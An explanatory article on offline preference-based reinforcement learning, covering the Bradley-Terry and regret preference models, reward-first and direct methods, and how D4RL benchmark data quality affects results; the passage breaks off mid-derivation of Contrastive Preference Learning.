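# Learning policies offline from trajectory preferences, and how data quality affects the result

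## Learning from recorded behaviour and comparisons

Offline preference-based learning trains a policy, the rule by which a robot or other agent chooses its actions, without letting the agent act while it learns. It uses a fixed set of recorded behaviour and a fixed set of judgements, each of which picks the better of two short recorded clips. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to collect as much reward as possible, but here nobody specifies the reward, so the judgements are used instead. The approach is most attractive where trial and error is dangerous or expensive and where people can recognise good behaviour more easily than they can specify it.

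### One task and two stores of data

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) wanted a small simulated robot to circle an open maze counter-clockwise without end. Their recordings showed the robot travelling between random start and goal points, and none contained a full circuit. One author watched pairs of clips and picked the clip closer to the desired circling. From those choices and the recordings, their method produced a policy that makes the robot circle the maze.

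At each time step $t$ the robot is in a state $s_t$ (here its position and velocity) and takes an action $a_t$ (a push in some direction). The policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. A trajectory is one recorded run, and a segment $\sigma=(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_k,a_k)$ is a short run of consecutive steps cut from it. The behaviour data $\mathcal{D}$ hold the trajectories. The preference set $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}$ holds pairs $(\sigma^+,\sigma^-)$, where $\sigma^+$ is the segment that the labeller judged better; some versions also allow a label for a tie. Behind the judgements lies an unknown reward $r(s,a)$, a number for how good each step is, and the aim is the policy with the highest expected return:

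$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In *Beyond Reward*, Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023) explain that the recorded trajectories provide information about the dynamics (for example, what happens when the robot pushes left), while the preferences provide information about the task. The recordings can therefore be mediocre or random, and they need not come from someone attempting the task.

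Labellers compare segments rather than whole trajectories because people struggle to judge long ones reliably. *PAWS* (2026) gives this reason for using fixed-length segments that are short enough to compare consistently but long enough to show behaviour that unfolds over time.

### From live feedback to fixed records

The modern form of preference learning was online. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had a person compare clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, while the agent was still learning a simulated robot task or an Atari game. At the same time, a neural network fitted a reward to the person's answers, and the agent tried to maximise that reward. As the agent improved, the person received new clips of its behaviour to compare. People took three to five seconds on average to answer, and the experiments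 with human labellers needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. Earlier researchers had asked for comparisons of whole trajectories, in much simpler problems.

All of this requires somewhere for the agent to practise. Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021) removed this requirement in a workshop paper, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*. They argued that showing a person a new behaviour requires either executing it on the physical machine, which can be unsafe, or simulating it faithfully enough for the person to judge. A policy trained in simulation must then also work on the real machine. Replaying a recorded segment is safe because the machine does not have to execute the behaviour again. Their method chose pairs of segments from the recordings, collected preference labels, fitted a reward and trained a policy on the same recordings.

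Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback during training improved performance and stopped the agent from exploiting errors in the learned reward. In offline learning, nobody sees the new policy's behaviour until training is over, so people can't label that behaviour to correct such errors during training.

Comparisons are useful when demonstrations and reward functions are hard to produce. A demonstration requires someone who can operate the machine well, which is difficult when the machine has many joints and a body unlike a human one. A reward function for a task such as "clean the table" is hard to write in terms of sensor readings, and an agent can score highly on a rough formula while leaving the table dirty. People can also give numerical ratings, but Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give in some domains, and that they were equally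 useful for learning. Each comparison provides at most one bit of information if ties are excluded, so the policy has to learn most of what it knows about the world from the recordings.

### What a comparison measures

To train on comparisons, one needs an assumption about where they come from. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each segment a score $f(\sigma)$ and makes the chance of preferring one segment depend on the difference in scores:

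$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{e^{f(\sigma^1)}}{e^{f(\sigma^1)}+e^{f(\sigma^2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(f(\sigma^1)-f(\sigma^2))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference in Elo points determining the expected chance of winning. Because the probability depends only on the difference, adding the same constant to both scores does not change the probability of any label. The formula approaches certainty as the lead grows, but a tired person still makes mistakes. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random, which caps the probability at 0.95.

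The formula leaves open what the score is. On the return-based account it is the total reward in the segment, $f(\sigma)=\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)$. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people respond instead to regret, meaning how far the actions in the segment fall short of optimal ones. Write $V^*(s)$ for the return that the best policy would collect from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ for the return from taking action $a$ first and acting optimally afterwards. Then

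$$f(\sigma)=-\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Each bracket is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other. Its negative is the optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a)$.

The return-based and regret-based models make different predictions in a simple case. A robot on a grid starts five cells from its goal and receives a reward of −1 per step until it arrives. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both segments have a return of −2, so the return-based model gives each a probability of 0.5 of being preferred. Regret differs between them. The best possible return from the start is −5. After two steps towards the goal, the robot has a return of −2 and can finish with a further −3, so its regret is zero. After two steps away, it has −2 and can do no better than a further −7, which gives a total of −9 and a regret of 4. The regret-based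 model therefore gives the approaching segment a probability of about 0.98. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) contains an example with the same figures. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023), whose method trains the policy on comparisons with no reward model, makes the same point with a reward given only at the goal, so that both segments have a return of zero.

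The return-based and regret-based models also differ when outcomes are random. Suppose an action wins 9 points or loses 10 with equal chance, while a safe alternative gives 0. The gamble is worth −0.5 on average, so it is a bad choice, yet the return-based model ranks it above the safe action when it happens to win. The regret-based model ranks the safe action first whether the gamble wins or loses. The two models are equivalent when nothing is random and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task.

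To compare how well return-based and regret-based models fit people's preferences, Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people about a delivery van on a grid. They measured each model's prediction error as the average negative log-probability of the answers, for which guessing gives 0.69. The return-based model scored 0.62 and the regret-based model 0.57. This favours the regret-based model, though neither predicts the answers very well, and the study used a single game without randomness whose scoring rules the participants had just learned. With large enough sets of labels, both models led to near-optimal policies.

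*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) later showed that people's preferences can be shifted towards either the return model or the regret model. Displaying each segment's return or regret beside the clips had this effect, and so did teaching people to calculate the quantity. The training in returns carried over to an unfamiliar game, but the training in regret did not, possibly because it had tired the participants. Rewording the question had a significant effect only in some settings. Closer conformance to a model did not guarantee a better result, since rewards learned from people trained to add up returns performed comparatively poorly. The right model of a preference set therefore depends partly on how the preferences were collected, which a user who inherits the labels may have no way to find out.

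### Copying the record or improving on it

Behaviour cloning is the simplest use of the behaviour data, and it ignores the preferences. It treats every recorded action as correct and raises its probability by maximising $\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}[\log\pi(a\mid s)]$. A policy cloned from the maze recordings would wander between random points, because that is the recorded behaviour. Small errors also compound, because one mistake takes the robot to a state that is rare in the data, where its next action is less reliable.

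Offline reinforcement learning aims to learn a policy that performs better than the recorded behaviour. It typically estimates the value of an action, $Q(s,a)$, by fitting it to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. This lets it join the first half of one run to the second half of another, so a robot can learn a full orbit from partial ones. A reward-first method gets the rewards from a model fitted to the preference labels, whereas a direct method trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

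The main obstacle is distribution shift, the mismatch between the states and actions in the recordings and those that the new policy would produce. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) explains how this mismatch leads to errors. The consistency rule needs values for next actions that are missing from the recordings, so the network has to estimate them. Because the rule then takes the maximum over all actions, it tends to select overestimates. These inflate the estimates for earlier states, and the policy learns to favour the overvalued actions. An online agent would try those actions and correct its estimates from the results, which is not possible in offline training.

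The usual remedy is pessimism, which means assigning low value to actions that the data do not support. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two approaches, keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour or learning a value function that lies below the true one. An earlier tutorial, *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), also describes using uncertainty estimates to measure how far the policy has strayed from the data. Kang and colleagues also list pessimism within a learned model of the environment. Too much pessimism keeps the policy so close to the recorded behaviour that it cannot improve on it.

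### Four things called data quality

When a paper reports that a method copes with "low-quality data", the phrase can refer to any of these:

- how good the recorded behaviour is, often given as the high-quality share, the fraction that comes from good behaviour;
- coverage, meaning how well the recordings include the states and actions that a good policy would visit (the proofs turn this into a coefficient);
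- how accurate the labels are, given as the label error rate;
- how many labels there are.

The quality of recorded behaviour and its coverage of different situations vary independently. A thousand recordings of a skilled robot tracing the same perfect orbit would show excellent behaviour but have very poor coverage, because they would contain nothing about how to get back after being nudged off course. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) describes this problem for data from a single policy, where the agent easily leaves the narrow region it has seen.

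A policy can perform much better than the recorded behaviour it learns from. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 random runs of a cart with a pole hinged to it, each 200 steps long. The pole was upright, with the cart in view, for about 23 steps per run. A policy trained on those runs and preference labels kept it there for about 111. When the goal was to spin the pole counter-clockwise, the figures were 72 and 190. Random runs were good enough for training because they covered many useful states and the labels supplied the goal.

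A policy learned from a few correct labels can still fall short of one trained on the true reward. In one of their mazes, Shin and colleagues used 15 labels that a script generated from the true reward, so all of them were correct. The resulting policy scored 86 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and one trained on the true reward scores 100. Label errors cannot explain the 14-point gap. Shin and colleagues suspect that comparing paths is an awkward way to convey a destination.

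A large set of labels can also be of poor quality. Suppose a hurried crowd supplies 10,000 labels for the orbiting robot and gets 30% of them wrong. Having so many labels helps average out random mistakes, but if half the crowd prefers the faster clip regardless of the robot's direction, more labels from the same crowd will repeat that error.

Most experiments judge whether a preference is wrong by the simulator's true reward. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but has not yet hit it; in the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because it ends before the crash. Preferring the second clip is sensible, but it counts as an error if preferences are judged by total reward within the clip.

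### The usual test data

Much of the evidence comes from *D4RL* (2020), a public collection of recorded data for offline reinforcement learning. Its most familiar tasks ask simulated bodies called HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D to run as fast as possible, and each comes with several sets of recordings. *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how they arise:

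| Set | Source of the recordings |
|---|---|
| Random | A policy with random initial settings |
| Medium | A policy trained to about a third of expert performance |
| Medium-replay | The experience stored while the medium policy was training |
| Medium-expert | Half medium data, half expert data |
| Expert | A fully trained policy |

These sets are still in use. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) tests on the medium and medium-expert sets. It says the weaker half of the medium-expert data may come from a random policy, so the names are not perfectly precise. The sets also do not isolate one kind of quality, because moving from medium-replay to expert data improves the behaviour but also replaces data from many successive policies with data from one.

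Researchers report results on a normalised score, which *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives as

$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\text{average return}-\text{random return}}{\text{expert return}-\text{random return}}$$

Returns are rescaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100, whichever dataset the policy was trained on. On HalfCheetah, a random policy's return is about −286 and the expert's is 12,135, so a return of 4,096 becomes a score of about 35. A policy scores above 100 if its return exceeds the expert's.

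Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, uses a simpler measure, the percentage of attempts that succeed. Hejna and colleagues chose six of its tasks, including opening a drawer and pressing a button. For each task, they trained a policy to roughly 50% success, recorded 2,500 episodes and cut out segments of 64 steps. A program then labelled pairs of segments using a trained expert's value function, so the labels reflect regret rather than return.

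A high score on D4RL is weaker evidence for preference learning than it looks, because an algorithm can score about as well on some of its datasets without informative rewards. Shin and colleagues replaced every reward in the data with the same constant, which removes all information about the task, and retrained with an offline algorithm called advantage-weighted regression. The return fell only from 4,096 to 3,984 on the HalfCheetah medium set and rose slightly on Hopper medium. They concluded that expert data, too, often need no learned reward, but their HalfCheetah results give this little support. The return on the expert set was 468 with true rewards and 511 with constant ones, both around 6 on the normalised scale, so both policies failed. The medium sets are better evidence that a learned reward can be unnecessary. In the larger maze, where the recordings show travel to many different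 goals, the return fell from 134.6 to 30.5, so a method does have to learn the task from the labels there.

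## Fitting a reward first, then training the policy

The reward-first method fits a reward function to the comparisons, uses it to assign a reward to every recorded step, and then runs an ordinary offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the data with these rewards. The method's main advantage is that it works with any existing offline algorithm, but that algorithm treats the estimated rewards as if they were true.

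### Fitting rewards to comparisons

The reward function $\hat r_\psi(s,a)$ is usually a small neural network with adjustable parameters $\psi$. It takes one state and one action and outputs a number. As in the return-based account, a segment's score in the Bradley-Terry model is the sum of these numbers. Training adjusts $\psi$ to make the observed labels as probable as possible, by minimising the logistic loss

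$$\mathcal{L}(\psi)=-\mathbb{E}_{(\sigma^+,\sigma^-)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}}\left[\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^+)-\hat R(\sigma^-))}}\right],\qquad \hat R(\sigma)=\sum_t \hat r_\psi(s_t,a_t)$$

If labellers may declare a tie, the loss counts it as half a vote for each segment.

For example, the network might predict rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 for the two steps of the preferred segment, and 0.2 and 0.3 for the two steps of the other. The segments' scores are the sums of these rewards, 1.0 and 0.5, so the predicted probability of the label is $1/(1+e^{-0.5})=0.622$ and the loss is $-\ln 0.622=0.474$. Training raises both rewards in the preferred segment and lowers both in the other. The gradient of the loss with respect to each of the four rewards has the same magnitude, $1-0.622=0.378$. This magnitude shrinks as the prediction improves, and is only 0.05 for a pair that the network already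 predicts with 95% confidence.

If the two rewards were 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, their sum would still be 1.0, so the probability, the loss and the push would all stay the same. The label fits equally well whether the robot did one excellent thing and then almost nothing, or two fairly good things, so we can't tell from it which step earned the preference. This credit-assignment problem gets worse as segments get longer, because a label on two 200-step segments constrains only the difference between two sums of 200 numbers.

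Other comparisons can help identify which steps matter, because the network tends to give similar rewards to similar steps. A step that appears mostly in preferred segments will get a higher reward than one that appears equally often in preferred and rejected segments. But if two actions always occur in the same segments, no number of labels will separate their rewards. The labels also don't determine the overall level of the rewards. Adding 1 to every step's reward doesn't change the predicted preferences when the segments have equal length, but it does affect the policy in tasks where a fall ends the run, because staying upright longer then earns more reward.

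### Putting rewards on the recordings

Once trained, the reward network relabels the behaviour data by adding a predicted reward to every transition, so that $(s,a,s')$ becomes $(s,a,\hat r,s')$. In *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024) fitted rewards to 2,000 labelled pairs for each dataset and then relabelled all the transitions, of which a medium locomotion dataset has a million. Fitting the reward took about two minutes, and training the policy took about ten hours.

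To find out what the extra recordings contributed, they also trained on the labelled segments alone. The average score over nine locomotion datasets fell from 82.9 to 73.4. About half of the total loss came from Hopper medium-replay, where the score dropped from 92.5 to 49.0, while the score on Hopper medium did not change. The labelled segments already cover much of the recorded behaviour, because 2,000 pairs of 200-step segments contain up to 800,000 steps, so the full and restricted data differ less than they seem to.

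### How the reward changes the policy

Advantage-weighted regression shows the effect of the reward most simply, because it is behaviour cloning with a weight on each recorded action. In its basic form, it takes the return-to-go, the total reward from a step to the end of that run, and subtracts $V(s)$, the return that the recorded behaviour gets on average from that state. The difference is the estimated advantage $\hat A$. The policy then maximises

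$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[e^{\hat A(s,a)/\beta}\,\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big]$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the weights differ. With $\beta=1$, an action with an advantage of 0.5 gets a weight of 1.65 and one with an advantage of −0.5 gets 0.61. If the reward network overestimates a step by 1, the action's advantage can rise by as much as 1 and its weight by a factor of 2.7. If every step has the same reward and all runs are equally long, the advantages are close to zero and the method is nearly plain cloning. That helps explain why constant rewards did so little damage in the HalfCheetah medium test of Shin and colleagues.

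In this form, an action gets credit only for what followed it in the same run. Implicit Q-learning, the offline algorithm in many of the comparisons below, also carries value from one run to another. It trains $Q(s,a)$ towards $\hat r+\gamma V(s')$, and it trains $V(s)$ to lie near the top of the $Q$-values of the actions recorded in similar states. For the second part it uses a lopsided squared error:

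$$\mathcal{L}_V=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\big|\tau-\mathbb{1}(u<0)\big|\;u^2\Big],\qquad u=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

With $\tau=0.9$, the loss penalizes an estimate of $V$ that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. If half the recorded actions in a state are worth 0 and half are worth 1, an ordinary average would put $V$ at 0.5, but this loss puts it at 0.9. The policy then learns by the same weighted cloning as before, with $Q-V$ as the advantage.

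Implicit Q-learning never estimates the value of an action that is missing from the recordings, which avoids the main error of offline learning, but it is not protected against a wrong reward. An overestimated reward raises $Q$, and the lopsided loss moves $V$ up towards $Q$ because the action looks good. The error then spreads through $V$ to every earlier state that leads there.

The scale of the rewards matters too. Tu and colleagues found that their reward network gave nearly the same output for very different states, which leaves the policy little to learn from. Stretching the outputs to a standard range makes the differences larger, but it also enlarges the errors. They therefore trained three reward networks, standardised the outputs of each, and averaged them, so that errors peculiar to one network partly cancel. This raised the average locomotion score only from 73.29 to 74.24 with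 implicit Q-learning, but from 51.86 to 64.08 with TD3+BC. TD3+BC is an algorithm that maximises estimated value while penalising departures from the recorded actions.

### Dividing credit within a segment

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, questioned the plain sum of rewards. A person watching a clip remembers what happened earlier in it and reacts strongly to a few moments, whereas the sum treats each step in isolation and counts all steps equally. Their model is a transformer, the kind of sequence-processing network that language models use. For each step it computes a reward $\hat r_t$ from the segment up to that point and a weight $w_t$ from the segment as a whole. The segment's score becomes

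$$f(\sigma)=\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t,\qquad \sum_t w_t=1$$

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.74, and rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.56. The model can therefore distinguish the two cases, which the plain sum could not. But the weights are learned from the same labels as the rewards, and many combinations of the two would fit a given label. Which combination the model learns depends on regularities across segments and the design of the network. The weights look sensible in the example that Kim and colleagues plotted, a four-legged robot in a maze, where the weight jumped when the robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped over.

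For the main test, Kim and colleagues labelled between 100 and 1,000 pairs per dataset themselves and fitted three kinds of reward model to the same labels. One was an ordinary network that takes a single step as input. Another was an LSTM, an older sequence network, which uses the history but doesn't weight the steps. They then trained every policy with implicit Q-learning.

| Tasks | True reward | Single-step network | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
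|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze (score) | 58.79 | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 |
| Hopper and Walker2D (score) | 84.37 | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 |
| Robot arm (% success) | 78.56 | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 |

The maze result is the most convincing, since the transformer beat the single-step network on all four datasets. Most of the locomotion gain comes from Hopper medium-replay, where the single-step network averaged 11.56 and varied widely between runs, while the transformer averaged 84.54. On Walker2D medium-replay, the single-step network scored slightly higher.

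It is less clear that the weights are responsible. When Kim and colleagues relabelled the recordings, they used $\hat r_t$ and dropped $w_t$, so the policy maximised a different total from the one fitted to the labels. The transformer also did well with scripted labels based on a plain sum of true rewards, where no moment deserved extra weight. Kim and colleagues suggest that seeing the history produces a more helpful reward even then. Some tasks do require history. They trained Hopper to do double backflips from 300 comparisons. A single-step reward failed on this task because one step does not show how many rotations came before it.

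Tu and colleagues did not find the same advantage in their tests. On the medium-replay locomotion sets, transformer rewards gave worse and less stable policies than single-step rewards. They suspect this is because the transformer had learned from 200-step segments, while the recorded runs can last 1,000 steps. When they cut a long Hopper run into pieces that the transformer could handle, the transformer's reward rose and fell every 200 steps, regardless of what the robot was doing. The single-step reward followed the robot's jumps, landings and final fall.

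*Optimal Reward Labeling* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses no reward network. It assigns a reward of +1 to every step in a preferred segment and −1 to every step in the other segment. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this choice maximizes the probability of the preference labels, because that probability rises as the gap between the two segments' reward sums widens. In the worked example, the sums become 2 and −2, the label's probability rises from 0.622 to 0.982, and the loss falls to 0.018.

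This labeling does not divide credit among the steps in a segment, so the offline algorithm has to do that. If the same step appears in three preferred segments and one rejected segment, its average label is 0.5. Exact repeats are rare when states and actions are continuous, so in practice the value network averages the labels of similar steps.

Xu and colleagues use these labels to link preference learning to ordinary offline learning. Fitting a reward network to the +1 and −1 labels moves its outputs in the same direction as fitting it to the comparison. If the comparison loss were linear, the two updates would be identical up to a constant factor. However, the loss is logistic, and its gradient shrinks as the network gets better at predicting a pair, so the two procedures are similar but can give different rewards.

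Their experiments used 20-step clips with labels that a program drew at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and the policy learned from those clips alone. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, the policy scored 91.9 with the +1 and −1 labels, 85.0 with the true rewards and 43.1 with a fitted reward network. On Hopper medium-replay, it scored 32.0 with the labels, 76.7 with the true rewards and 3.5 with the fitted network. The labels beat the fitted reward on both datasets but matched the true rewards only on HalfCheetah. The HalfCheetah result fits the earlier sign that some D4RL datasets need little reward information. The fitted-reward baseline also looks weak. Tu and colleagues list a score of 91.0 for implicit Q-learning with a fitted reward on the same HalfCheetah dataset, although that policy had human labels and all the recordings to learn from.

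In *DPR* (2025), Pang, Wang and colleagues likewise count every step of a preferred segment as a positive example, but they learn a graded reward from these examples. They use a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, which learns to recover data after someone has added random noise. Here the data are single state-action pairs. If $\epsilon$ is the noise and $\hat\epsilon$ is the network's estimate of it, then

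$$D(s,a)=e^{-\lVert\epsilon-\hat\epsilon\rVert^2}$$

is 1 for a perfect estimate and close to 0 for a poor one. Training maximises $\log D$ over the steps of preferred segments and $\log(1-D)$ over the steps of rejected ones. The network thus becomes good at recovering steps that are typical of preferred behaviour and bad at recovering the rest. The reward for a step is $-\log(1-D)$, averaged over several noise levels, so a $D$ of 0.5 gives a reward of 0.69 and a $D$ of 0.9 gives 2.30.

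A mediocre segment counts as positive whenever its rival was worse. To address this, Pang and colleagues built a conditional version that labels each step for the network as preferred or rejected, then compares how well the network recovers the step under each label. The two steps in the worked example still get the same target, so again only other segments can separate them.

Pang and colleagues tested both versions on human labels from a crowd of annotators, with three offline algorithms. One of these, conservative Q-learning, lowers its value estimates for actions that are missing from the recordings. These are their average scores over the nine locomotion datasets:

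| Offline algorithm | Single-step network | Transformer | Diffusion | Conditional diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 52.40 | 57.01 | 75.50 | 77.64 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 72.71 | 71.49 | 78.75 | 79.27 |
| TD3+BC | 45.87 | 51.77 | 79.53 | 81.12 |

Because each row changes only the reward model, the table is good evidence that the diffusion rewards suit these tasks, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the offline algorithm. Conditional diffusion adds about 7 points with implicit Q-learning and 35 with TD3+BC. Part of the gain with TD3+BC may reflect the scale of the rewards rather than better credit assignment, since Tu and colleagues added 12 points to TD3+BC just by standardising the rewards. The diffusion reward is also always positive, which may favour staying upright in Hopper and Walker2D regardless of the labels. On harder tasks with a simulated hand,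 conditional diffusion raised the average for implicit Q-learning from 20.09 to 28.97, while the other two algorithms stayed below 7 with every reward model. Pang and colleagues say it is unclear why diffusion outperforms the traditional model.

Information beyond these comparisons can also help divide the credit, such as rankings of several segments, a better choice of pairs to label, or demonstrations that show which steps matter.

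### How reward errors create false shortcuts

A wrong reward does more harm when the algorithm can combine pieces of different runs, because it can then choose the combination whose reward is most overestimated. Tu and colleagues illustrate this with a small problem in which an agent starts in state $s_1$ or $s_2$, passes through $s_3$ or $s_4$, and ends in $s_5$ or $s_6$. The true reward for the step from $s_4$ to $s_5$ is 2, but the reward model predicts 3.

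Suppose the other true rewards are 2 for $s_1\to s_3$, 2 for $s_3\to s_5$, 1.5 for $s_1\to s_4$, 3 for $s_2\to s_4$ and 0 for $s_4\to s_6$. The reward model predicts all of these correctly except $s_2\to s_4$, for which it predicts 2.

| Route | In the recordings? | True total | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1\to s_3\to s_5$ | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| $s_1\to s_4\to s_6$ | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| $s_2\to s_4\to s_5$ | Yes | 5 | 5 |
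| $s_2\to s_4\to s_6$ | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| $s_1\to s_4\to s_5$ | No | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The estimated totals put the four recorded routes in the correct order, so the reward model would predict the better route in every comparison between them. But an algorithm that passes values from run to run will value going from $s_1$ to $s_4$ at 4.5 and going to $s_3$ at 4. It therefore takes the joined route and gets 3.5, when it could have gotten 4 by going to $s_3$. Pessimism about unsupported actions does not prevent this, because both steps are in the recordings. The error comes from credit assignment. The reward model gave $s_4\to s_5$ one point that belonged to $s_2\to s_4$, so its estimate for the joined route is one point too high.

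A policy based only on complete runs, such as the Decision Transformer, would avoid the mistake. It learns to predict the recorded action from the recent states and actions and the return-to-go. When it acts, the user sets a high target return. The recordings contain two runs from $s_1$, with totals of 4 and 1.5, so a high target leads it to $s_3$. However, it is also poor at joining runs when joining them would be right.

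In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization (DTR), the method of Tu and colleagues, combines a Decision Transformer with a value function. At training step $k$, the policy minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DT}}-\lambda(k)\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,\hat a)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DT}}$ measures the error in predicting the recorded actions and states, $\hat a$ is the policy's own action, and $Q$ comes from the rewards estimated by the three standardised networks described above. The weight $\lambda$ starts at zero and grows steadily, so the policy first learns to reproduce recorded runs and then shifts towards actions with higher estimated value. When it acts, the policy proposes one action for each of five target returns, ranging from half to twice the best return in the data, and takes the action with the highest $Q$.

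The average scores over the nine locomotion datasets, again with crowd labels, show what each part contributes:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Decision Transformer alone | 67.49 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 73.29 |
| Decision Transformer with $Q$, fixed weight | 78.32 |
| The same, with standardised rewards | 79.63 |
| The same, with a growing weight | 80.30 |
| Both additions (DTR) | 82.88 |

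The strongest earlier method, which uses a diffusion model to generate improved trajectories and then copies them, scored 77.42. The fixed-weight version of DTR, which Tu and colleagues adapted from an existing offline algorithm, achieved just over half of DTR's lead over implicit Q-learning. Their two additions supplied the remaining 4.6 points and cut the average standard deviation between runs from 4.36 to 1.20.

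The Decision Transformer alone did worse than implicit Q-learning, the opposite of what the small example would suggest. On these datasets, joining runs seems to do more good than harm even when the rewards are imperfect, and limiting it gives the best results. With true rewards, the growing weight made little difference and standardising the rewards lowered the scores considerably, which gives some support to the idea that these additions compensate for reward errors. This evidence is indirect, since the scores do not measure how often a policy followed a false shortcut.

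On the simulated hand, DTR averaged 49.11, against 41.29 for the Decision Transformer and 38.10 for implicit Q-learning. Better rewards improved DTR only slightly. When Pang and colleagues used their conditional diffusion reward with DTR, its locomotion average rose from 81.49 to 82.52. Scores improved on all three Walker2D sets but fell from 93.04 to 80.99 on Hopper medium-replay.

### What the benchmark scores can show

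Comparing reward models on the same recordings, labels and offline algorithm can show which works better in that setting. Comparing numbers between papers is much riskier. For implicit Q-learning with a fitted reward, Tu and colleagues report an average of 38.10 on the six hand datasets and Pang and colleagues report 20.09, although both took their human labels from the same public collection, Uni-RLHF. This 18-point gap is larger than the improvement either paper claims on those tasks. Tu and colleagues also copied several of their locomotion baselines from other papers, so tuning and implementation may differ even within one table.

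Evaluation is also a problem, because people provide the labels but the simulator's reward determines the score. Tu and colleagues suggest that this mismatch may have lowered their HalfCheetah results, because the simulator can reward running on two legs, which people may not want. A policy that follows the labels faithfully would then score lower.

Comparing scores across the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert sets doesn't isolate the effect of data quality either, because the labels change along with the recordings. In the comparison by Tu and colleagues, implicit Q-learning scored 43.3 on HalfCheetah medium and 38.0 on medium-replay. The medium-replay set contains different behaviour, but it also has 201 runs instead of 999 and its own 2,000 labels, possibly with a different error rate. Any of these differences could explain the gap of about five points.

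## Training the policy directly on comparisons

A direct method adjusts the policy until its action probabilities fit the labels. It has no reward network whose errors an offline algorithm could exploit. This makes training simpler, but most direct methods also lack the value estimates that carry information from one recording to another, so the policy has to learn more from the labels. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), by Hejna and colleagues, shows both effects.

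### From regret to a loss on the policy

CPL starts from the regret-based account, in which a segment's score is the discounted sum of its optimal advantages, $f(\sigma)=\sum_t\gamma^t A^*(s_t,a_t)$. One could fit a network to $A^*$ and then derive a policy from it. CPL skips that stage with an identity from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its actions varied:

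$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

The temperature $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus, and $Q^*$ and $V^*$ now include future bonuses as well as rewards.

In a single state, the best policy maximises the average of $Q^*(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$ over its own actions. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot help, which requires this quantity to be the same for every action. Its common value is the value of the state, $V^*(s)$. Rearranging gives

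$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$$

For example, let $\alpha=1$ and let two actions have $Q^*$-values of 3 and 1. The best policy chooses them with probabilities 0.881 and 0.119, whose logarithms are −0.127 and −2.127. The value of the state is 3.127, so the advantages are 3 − 3.127 = −0.127 and 1 − 3.127 = −2.127, which equal the logarithms.

CPL replaces the unknown advantages in the Bradley-Terry model with the log-probabilities of the policy in training. The loss is then

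$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}}(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}_{(\sigma^+,\sigma^-)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}}\left[\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(S^+-S^-)}}\right],\qquad S^{\pm}=\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t^{\pm}\mid s_t^{\pm})$$

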